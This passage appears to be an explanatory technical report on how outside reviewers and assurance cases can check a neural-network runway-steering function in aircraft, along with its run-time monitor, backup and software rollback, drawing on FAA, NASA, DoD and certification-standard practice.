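The FAA announced on 17 July that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July (FAA, 2026). It had taken this task away in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. These certificates cover finished aircraft, so the decision doesn't give Boeing new authority to approve designs, such as a new AI function.

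The FAA first returned only part of Boeing's authority to issue certificates. Under an arrangement the agency announced in September (FAA, 2025), it and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the quality findings were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. The agency said full delegation would let its inspectors spend more time identifying risks earlier in manufacturing. It will continue its own inspections and audits.

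This is better evidence than the FAA had for an earlier attempt. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the 2023 attempt had no objective criteria and, for the 787, relied on only three inspections. Even if all three were clean, they would show only that fewer than 63% of aircraft had a problem, at 95% confidence.

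Comparable findings do not prove that either group finds everything, because both may overlook the same defects. Two teams could test this by inspecting the same aircraft separately. If one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10 and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

The teams have found 14 different defects between them, so about one probably remains. The same method would work for two teams reviewing an AI inhibit. It assumes that each team's misses are independent of the other's, so the estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same kind of fault.

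### NASA's outside reviewers

NASA separates its reviewers from developers more thoroughly. It requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for projects including human spaceflight, those that cost more than $1 billion, and some cheaper ones with important payloads. Senior officials can add others. NASA's IV&V facility in West Virginia does the work unless the agency approves another provider, which can't belong to a company associated with the developer.

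One reason for this separation is NASA's experience with the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station. NASA reports that its best engineers had worked on both, yet problems emerged well into operations. New tools and perspectives revealed faults that experts on the systems had missed.

The arrangement still has gaps. The reviewers are supposed to choose their own scope, but they also negotiate their plan with the project. If NASA can't afford to review a project that qualifies, the project must pay for IV&V itself or obtain a waiver. A small experimental satellite, where an AI function might fly first, would probably not qualify unless an official selected it.

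Funding is uncertain too. The White House's 2026 budget request would have cut the facility's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million (Beard, 2025, *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*). NASA said the aim was to consolidate its technical authority programme (Fernandez, *Trump considering cuts to NASA IV&V center in Fairmont*). Congress gave NASA as a whole far more than the request, about $24.4 billion judging by figures in the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), but that total doesn't show how much went to IV&V. Even if the reviewers kept complete technical and managerial independence, a cut of two thirds would have limited what they could examine.

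In May 2026, the acting director of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center told staff that the agency would bring important positions into the civil service, starting at the IV&V facility. She wrote that the aim was stronger technical authority and in-house expertise, in a message reposted in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026). Permanent staff may find it easier to deliver bad news than contractors who need their contract renewed. But Goddard also builds spacecraft, so an assessor should ask who sets the reviewers' priorities and decides their promotions.

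### Military operational testing

The US armed forces distinguish developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing supports the engineers during design and checks whether a system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether ordinary military users can carry out a mission with it in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that the Air Force traditionally completed one before starting the other. This sequence suits AI poorly because developers keep retraining the models.

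The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers of AI to keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developer's sets and that the developer never sees. The set should represent real operations, include conditions absent from training and allow for erroneous inputs.

The manual also requires programme managers to give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers help write the contracts so that they can also obtain the trained parameters, the training settings and access to the developer's configuration records. They have to do this before the contract is signed, because a developer whose contract lacks these terms can refuse access or charge for it.

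Under the manual, test organisations should support ways to disengage a fielded system and to return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual doesn't require them to stage a failure and measure how long either control takes. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it wouldn't cover a model that learned to fly by trial and reward.

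The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work for major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous government staff. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee programmes adequately.

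Some of the central office's work may have duplicated that of the armed services' own operational test agencies, which can continue to run tests. But fewer people outside the services can now question a weak test plan, and AI makes those plans harder to judge.

More recent guidance has concentrated on developmental testing. It includes the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a guidebook on autonomous systems that the department completed in September (Department of Defense, 2025). The department, now also called the Department of War, has since issued a manual on developmental cyber testing, according to Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026). Better developmental tests can find faults earlier, but they don't replace a judgement from outside the programme.

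### Who knows enough to review an AI function

People usually argue that industry should do much of the reviewing because it knows the system best. View from the Wing makes this case for Boeing, whose engineers vastly outnumber the FAA's. The argument is stronger for AI because the developer often owns the simulator, the training data and the tools, and employs the specialists. A reviewer of the General Electric runway network would need the flight simulator that produced its training pictures, or some other way to make new ones.

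Outside expertise is scarce. The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and a speaker told the committee that Air Force testers had no traditional training for the task. Even the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with members from nine countries and the European Union, lacked a maintenance specialist and could not judge whether the 737 MAX's design was suitable for maintenance.

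Knowing how a system works does not give someone the standing to judge it. At an industry panel covered by Aerospace America, Kim Wasson of the aircraft developer Joby said that setting AI safety requirements had to be a partnership, and that industry needs agencies with both deep expertise and an independent position. This seems right. The developer's engineers should explain the system and help run the tests, but reviewers need enough access to check the explanation and enough authority to reject it.

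### Five tests of a review

These ideas lead to five questions about any review of an inhibit or rollback exercise. Some are based directly on published rules or findings, and others are inferences.

| Can the reviewers … | Basis |
|---|---|
| choose some scenarios that the developer hasn't seen? | The Department of Defense manual requires this for test data. Applying it to staged failures is an inference |
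| obtain the raw data and the exact build? | The same manual requires access to data, models and configuration records. Checking the exact installed build is a small extension |
| use a separate simulator? | Inferred from a gap in Boeing's simulator |
| record dissent? | Inferred from the pressure and barriers that the Joint Authorities Technical Review found |
| withhold acceptance? | Regulators can refuse a certificate. Giving reviewers similar power over an exercise is an inference |

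A few unseen scenarios can reveal that a developer has tuned a monitor to the known ones. Suppose the monitor passes every published scenario but fails on 20% of similar ones. Ten unseen scenarios have an 89% chance of exposing at least one failure. Once the developer receives the results, those scenarios are no longer unseen, so reviewers have to keep adding new ones. For a rollback exercise, reviewers could secretly choose which version is defective, or give the team a failing sensor and no defective version.

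The raw data should include the runs that the developer declared void. Suppose a report lists 299 clean trials, enough to claim a failure rate below 1%, and 12 void runs. If a reviewer finds that one of the 12 was a real failure, the team would have needed 473 trials to support the same claim. Reviewers should also themselves calculate the fingerprints of the installed files. In a rollback exercise, they need to do this before and after the reversion, and check the calibration, operating limits and crew procedures too.

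The 737 MAX shows why a separate simulator is useful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, which pilots have to use after operating the cutout switches. This force rises with the aircraft's speed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position. Reviewers who relied on that simulator could not have learned how hard the wheel was to turn.

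A second full simulator may be too expensive, but a reviewer can still find a large error with a simple model. In the runway scenario, the earlier formula for the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline needs only the drift speed, so a reviewer can work it out on a calculator. If the developer's simulator gives a much smaller distance, the reviewer has good reason to ask why the two results differ.

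Reviewers need to send their objections, in their own words, to the person who decides whether to accept the exercise, so that dissent can affect the decision. The developer can add a reply but should not be able to edit or remove the objections. A specific objection, such as "nobody tested the backup on a wet runway," also gives the developer something to answer in the assurance case.

The reviewers' power to withhold acceptance works best when everyone has agreed on the pass criteria beforehand, because otherwise a refusal can look like personal preference. A senior official may still need to overrule the reviewers, for example when grounding a fleet would create a greater danger. That official should give the reasons in writing and take responsibility for the decision.

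A small developer may not be able to arrange all five at once. Access to the raw data and the exact build should come first, because without it reviewers can't tell whether the exercise tested the system that will fly.

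## How test evidence supports or defeats an assurance case

Reviewers who can withhold acceptance need a precise statement to accept or reject. In an *assurance case*, the developer states what should be true of the system and gives the reasons for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance as requiring a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. A case for an inhibit therefore has to specify how often the inhibit may fail and in which conditions, which successful test reports alone don't do.

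For the runway monitor on the scenario card, the parts of a case might be:

- a *claim*, which is a statement that can be true or false: the monitor detects a 1.5-metre position error within half a second
- *evidence* that a reviewer can inspect: recordings of 300 injected errors
- an *argument* that connects the two: the injected errors resemble those the network makes
- an *assumption* that the argument needs but does not prove: the monitor's satellite position is accurate
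- a *defeater*, which is a specific reason to doubt any of the others

A recording of the monitor missing a 2-metre error is a *rebutting* defeater, because it contradicts the claim. A fault in the clock that timed the recordings is an *undermining* defeater, because it invalidates the evidence but leaves open whether the claim is true. Giving the monitor perfect position data in every run creates an *undercutting* defeater, because the recordings are accurate but don't show how the monitor would perform with the worse data it gets in service. A rebutting defeater usually means changing the system or the claim, while the other two require better evidence.

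Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook when testing neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can achieve full structural coverage of a network, because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree. A developer could therefore truthfully report 100% coverage while giving the reviewer almost no useful information.

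Assumptions need checking too. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024) asks engineers to check the component, the assumptions about its surroundings, and whether the two together have the required effect. If a component is acceptable only when people behave in a certain way, someone has to find out whether they do. Boeing made this kind of assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

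### The Overarching Properties

Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* explains the terms used in the three Overarching Properties. The *desired behaviour* is everything the stakeholders need, including what regulations and the safety assessment require. The *defined intended behaviour* is the written record of that behaviour.

| Property | What the developer has to show | How a runway inhibit could lack it |
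|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written record is correct and complete | The requirements call for stopping wrong output but don't mention that something must then steer |
| Correctness | The product matches the record in all foreseeable conditions | The switch takes 0.4 seconds when the requirement allows 0.1 |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the record doesn't require has no unacceptable impact | A leftover maintenance mode can turn the monitor off in flight |

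The rules for showing these properties also require the developer to keep all the evidence under change control, and require the product to be correct when it works as part of the whole system or in a representative environment. Testing a monitor alone on a desktop computer would not be enough.

Early work on the properties tried to add criteria for judging whether a product has them. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so the properties were published without the criteria. Leaving the criteria out makes the properties flexible enough for neural networks, but the applicant and the authority have to agree each time on how much evidence is enough.

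### The arguments for the runway function

Paul and colleagues wrote one argument for each property. Each consists of a claim about the network and its input filter, a justification and a set of premises, and every premise needs its own evidence. They had developed the first version for a battery monitor in a flight recorder's backup power supply. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, explain its ten premises, which amount to the following:

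- **Intent:** The requirements cover all the stakeholders' constraints, and engineers can verify them. The training data contain no malicious examples. The component deals properly with abnormal inputs.
- **Correctness:** The developer trained the network on the intended data. The separate data used to qualify it adequately represent the foreseeable conditions. The component meets its requirements, and the installed version handles abnormal inputs.
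- **Innocuity:** The safety assessment identifies every failure that could have an unacceptable impact, and the requirements deal with each one.

Paul and colleagues changed the last premise because of the runway function. A network can't catch all its own mistakes, so they now allow a requirement on other equipment, such as the flight management system's ten-cycle warning, to deal with a failure.

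The Innocuity argument depends only on such a requirement existing. Engineers verify separately, usually under conventional standards, that the flight management system meets it. This division of work is reasonable, but someone could complete the argument about the network before anyone had tested the warning. A reviewer should therefore ask for both sets of evidence together. A wrong value shared by all three networks also remains a defeater, because the warning is known to miss it.

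A similar assumption applies to the cameras, because the argument takes for granted that engineers have verified the image pre-processing separately.

Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal input well enough to design the filter, and how to test efficiently whether data represent complicated operating conditions. Both gaps directly affect the premises. Until engineers can define an abnormal input, they can't fully support either Intent or Correctness.

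Daw and Holloway report that the battery monitor case study established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because the data were not representative enough. The developers trained the battery-health network on data from three laboratory batteries and checked it on a fourth. Doubt about Correctness also casts some doubt on the Innocuity result, because in the 2023 version Paul and colleagues relied on requirements to deal with failures, which works only if the component meets those requirements.

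### AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

AMLAS (*Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*) is a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verifying the model and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the argument that uses it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the sources for aviation's planned joint standard on machine learning.

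The York method gives more practical help with training data than the Overarching Properties do. But it starts from existing safety requirements for the whole system, and an inhibit mostly becomes relevant at the last stage, when engineers integrate the model and plan for its errors. The monitor, switch and backup may contain no machine learning, so evidence for them has to come from outside the York method.

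Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, concerns the quality of the reasoning and applies to any technology. Each step in a case must include a *side-claim* that explains why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. If a team tests one build and flies another, for example, the side-claim would be that the two behave identically. Reviewers record defeaters as they find them. The case is ready when they have resolved every defeater or judged the remaining doubt acceptably small, and don't expect new information to change the decision.

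Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers also assess how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose they think an inhibit is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If a sound inhibit passes a test 99% of the time and an unsound one passes 20% of the time, a pass should raise their confidence that the inhibit is sound from 50% to 83%. If an unsound inhibit would also pass 99% of the time, a pass should leave their confidence at 50%.

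An assessor can combine the three approaches. The Overarching Properties set out what to show, AMLAS helps produce evidence about the model, and Assurance 2.0 helps judge whether the whole argument holds.

### A worked argument for the inhibit

The following argument uses the runway system from the scenario card. Its main claim is that, at speeds up to 30 m/s, the inhibit stops unsafe network output before the aircraft goes more than 5 metres off the centreline, on at least 99% of demands by day and at least 99% by night. The 99% figure is only illustrative, because a system whose failure could be catastrophic would need a much stricter one.

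| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Defeater to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects unsafe output | Runs with stuck, biased, delayed, oscillating and plausible errors, including some the network made itself | The monitor and networks share a source of error |
| The switch has authority | An analysis of every path from the networks to the steering, and a proof of the switch logic | A second data bus bypasses the switch |
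| Action comes in time | Times from a single clock, at the highest approved speed and computer load | The team stopped timing when the switch moved |
| The backup is safe | Recoveries from the worst positions and headings at which it could take over | The backup needs a sensor that has failed |
| All of this holds in degraded and adversarial conditions | The same tests at night, on a wet runway, with failed sensors and during attacks on the monitor's data and updates | The team degraded only the networks' inputs |

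The last sub-claim applies to each of the other four, so with five difficult conditions the team has 20 combinations of sub-claim and condition to cover. A reviewer can quickly see which combinations have no evidence.

The wording of the detection claim also matters because, as Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a monitor can check only what engineers can specify precisely. It can check whether an aircraft has left a defined area, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. The runway monitor therefore compares two positions instead of checking whether a network interpreted its image correctly.

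Writing out the argument reveals a gap in this design. The monitor catches only position errors above 1.5 metres, so the argument has to show that any other error is harmless. A smaller position error probably is, because the aircraft would settle less than 1.5 metres further to one side. But the networks also estimate heading, which the monitor doesn't check. If the flight management system used the simple steering rule from the study by Julian and colleagues, the same 10-degree error in every heading estimate would make the aircraft settle 0.008 × 10 ÷ 0.015, or about 5.3 metres, off centre. The networks would report that distance correctly, so the monitor would do nothing.

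This is a rebutting defeater for the main claim, found with one line of arithmetic. The designer could have the monitor compare headings as well, or act whenever the independent position shows the aircraft too far from the centreline. Until the designer makes one of these changes, successful position-error tests cannot support the claim, no matter how many there are.

The failure rates behind the four basic sub-claims can also add up. If the monitor, switch, timing and backup each failed on 1% of demands, the inhibit could fail on as many as 4%. Measuring the overall rate takes less effort with end-to-end runs, while separate tests help explain why a run failed. The case also needs a claim that the inhibit leaves correctly working networks in control.

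In one published example, Rowanhill and colleagues argued that a filter keeps a neural-network controller within its safety constraints. Their arguments require 51 pieces of evidence, of which eleven are proofs, equations or mathematical analyses and only one is classed as performance analysis and testing. Their main claim is about a command that is safe if the vehicle carries it out correctly. The runway argument also covers the aircraft's movement, so it needs more tests with real steering equipment.

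### A shorter argument for rollback

For rollback, the main claim might be that if an update is faulty or compromised, the operator will stop using the function across the fleet within a day of the first report and restore an approved earlier set on every aircraft within 14 days.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No aircraft uses the function after the first day | Records of when each crew received the instruction, and a check of later flights |
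| Engineers identify the bad version in time | Blind exercises, including some in which the version is not to blame |
| The approved set is available and loads | Loads from the stored copy onto every hardware type in the fleet |
| The restored set behaves as it did when approved | Recorded pictures replayed from the camera stage onward, and new tests of the inhibit |
| An attacker cannot block or exploit the process | A compromised-update exercise, with an inspection that does not rely on the affected computer |

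The first sub-claim applies only to a function the aircraft can fly without. If the function is essential, the operator would have to ground the aircraft, and the claim should include that requirement.

### How particular results change the arguments

Suppose a team runs 300 demands by day without a failure and 300 at night with one failure, in which the backup took over late, after 3.9 seconds, and the aircraft went 5.4 metres off centre. The daytime results still support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. At night, one failure in 300 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%, so the team can no longer make that claim, although the result doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%.

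The team could narrow the claim to daylight, but only after finding the cause. If the networks' estimates were noisier at night and kept interrupting the half second of disagreement that the monitor needs, the daytime results still stand. But if the monitor's computer restarted during that run, the same failure could happen in daylight. Someone or something must also enforce the narrower operational design domain (ODD) by keeping the function off at night, including on a flight that leaves in daylight and lands after dark. To restore the night claim, the team would have to correct the fault and run a new series of night tests.

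A pass in a simulator that shares the developer's assumptions supports the claim less than it seems to, but the shared assumptions don't show that the claim is false. Suppose the simulator assumes that the backup can always straighten the aircraft in 1.5 seconds, when it needs 2.5 on a wet runway. Every simulated recovery will look fast whether or not the backup is safe. The team needs new evidence for the sub-claim about recovery time, such as measurements of braking and steering on a wet surface. The same runs may still be good evidence that the switch works, if they used the real switch, because that result doesn't depend on the assumed recovery time.

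The third result is a successful rollback of a package nobody had tampered with. It supports the sub-claims about availability and loading, and perhaps the one about behaviour. It does not show that the operator could recover from a compromised update, because the test included nothing designed to resist removal or display a false version number. Narrowing the ODD, for example by excluding night flights, can't fill this gap because an operator can't choose to operate only when there are no attackers. The claim about ordinary faults can therefore remain, but the claim about compromised updates needs new evidence.

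The fourth result is a year of service, say 20,000 landings, in which the inhibit never acted. If recordings confirm that the networks' output was safe every time, unsafe output probably occurs on fewer than 0.015% of landings, which helps in estimating how often the aircraft will need the inhibit. But the year doesn't support the claim that the inhibit works on 99% of demands, because there were no demands. That claim still rests on the earlier tests. Without the recordings, the year is even less informative, because the inhibit would also not have acted if the monitor had missed an error. An operator can get new evidence by injecting faults during maintenance, which would also reveal a switch that has seized since the aircraft entered service.

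### Which evidence lapses after an update

According to Neogi, engineers have to re-evaluate whether AI components still satisfy their safety arguments as the components change. Repeating every test after every change would make frequent updates impractical, but engineers can work out which results depended on what changed.

| Evidence | After retraining the network | After loosening the monitor's threshold | After changing the flight computer |
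|---|---|---|---|
| The network's accuracy on test pictures | Lapses | Stands | Needs a repeat on the new computer |
| Detection of errors the network made itself | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Detection of scripted errors at the network's output | Stands, if the new network makes similar errors | Lapses | Lapses |
| Proof of the switch logic | Stands | Stands | Stands for the logic, but not for its timing |
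| The backup's recoveries | Stand for the positions tested | Need repeats from further off centre | Lapse |
| Rate of false interventions | Lapses | Stands as an upper limit | Lapses |

Scripted errors are especially useful for a model that changes often, because the test equipment produces them, so retraining can't alter them. The team still has to check the retrained network for failures the scripts don't cover.

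A team could decide what to repeat as follows:

1. It compares every installed item with the last version that reviewers examined as a whole.
2. It traces each changed item to the evidence that depended on it.
3. It asks whether the change could have altered each result. If nobody can explain why not, the evidence lapses.
4. It first repeats the runs that passed by the smallest margin.
5. It runs a fixed set of end-to-end demands in any case, to catch dependencies that nobody recorded.

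The fourth step can quickly expose a problem. On the scenario card, an aircraft drifting at 1.5 m/s should get no further than 4.65 metres off centre. If the developer raises the monitor's threshold from 1.5 to 2 metres, the same run would reach 5.15 metres and fail. A run at 1 m/s would still pass at 4.1 metres, so a team that repeated only that run would miss the problem.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis for any change to the computer or software platform that runs the model, and earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

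Evidence can also become outdated even when nobody has changed a file. Neogi warns of *criticality creep*, in which people come to depend on a component for more important tasks than its developers planned. For example, the runway function might start as a backup for when pilots are incapacitated. If airlines began to use it on ordinary landings, it would be used far more often and in a different mix of conditions, and the old trials might no longer represent that use.

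### How much credit a strong monitor earns

Developers hope that a well-assured monitor will let them use a less-assured model. Rowanhill and colleagues explain that without run-time assurance, safety follows from properties of the controller and the vehicle. With it, safety follows from controller properties that may be easier to verify, and from properties of the vehicle and the protective equipment. The developer then has less to prove about the network but much more to prove about the rest of the system.

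Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of assurance cases, from those that rely entirely on the AI component's guards and backups to those that rely on full assurance of the AI itself. Most real designs will probably fall in between.

For conventional software, DO-178C already lets a developer assign monitored software a level based on loss of its function, which may be less severe than a malfunction. The monitor must meet the level for the malfunction, detect enough of the relevant faults and be independent of the software it monitors. This doesn't lower the runway network's level unless an independent backup keeps steering, because losing the function is just as catastrophic as a malfunction.

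Even then, ARP4754A, the guidance for developing whole aircraft systems, limits the credit. The guidance requires either one part at level A or two at level B, and no other part below level C, when a catastrophic failure can happen only if several independent parts fail. A level-C network with a level-A monitor and backup might therefore seem acceptable.

Regulators have been more cautious with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before the end of 2025, reported that EASA would at first accept no machine-learning items at level A or B, and would allow no reduction in level simply because a learned component was part of a larger system. The FAA also allowed no such reduction for a Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes, although the function was only at level D and a pilot was always involved. The first edition of the joint industry standard was also due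 to cover only levels C and D. It isn't clear from this account whether an independent monitor and backup could justify assigning the runway network level C in the first place, so an applicant should settle that with the authority before basing a design on it.

*Common-cause failure*, as when fog disabled both the model and its monitor in the earlier example, sets a limit that no standard can remove. If a model gives unsafe output on a fraction *m* of landings, and a fraction *c* of those errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor, then

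rate of unstopped errors ≥ *m* × *c*.

If *c* is 1%, even an otherwise perfect monitor can reduce the rate by at most a factor of 100. Such causes may lie in the data rather than in weather or wiring. Suppose the developer used a survey of the runway to label the training pictures and then loaded the same survey into the monitor. A 3-metre error in the surveyed centreline would make the trained model and the monitor wrong by the same amount, so they would agree and the monitor would miss the error.

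If the monitor is strong, the developer can therefore provide less evidence that the network is always right. The developer still needs good evidence of how often and why the network goes wrong, because nobody can estimate *m* or *c* without it.

### The criticism that assurance cases invite confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and can nearly always find some. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

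The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports the objection. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the danger. The assumption probably seemed reasonable because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years.

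Supporters of assurance cases reply that other methods have the same weakness. An engineer filling in a checklist can also look only for reasons to tick each box, and a reviewer may find it harder to see why the whole list should make the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on what could go wrong.

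Another reply is to make the search for doubts part of the method, as Assurance 2.0 does with defeaters. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, went further and based confidence in a claim on how many of the identified doubts engineers had eliminated. This encourages engineers to look for problems, but they can improve their score by listing doubts that are easy to answer. Eliminating nine doubts out of ten also gives little reason for confidence if the remaining doubt is that the monitor ignores heading.

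Replies to defeaters are convincing only if someone other than the case's author looks for the defeaters. Reviewers could write down their own doubts before they read the developer's evidence, so that they don't focus on questions the evidence already answers. The review's organiser could also plant a few errors in a copy of the case, such as a test result from the wrong software version. If the reviewers find only two of five planted errors, their failure to find other faults is weak evidence that the case is sound.
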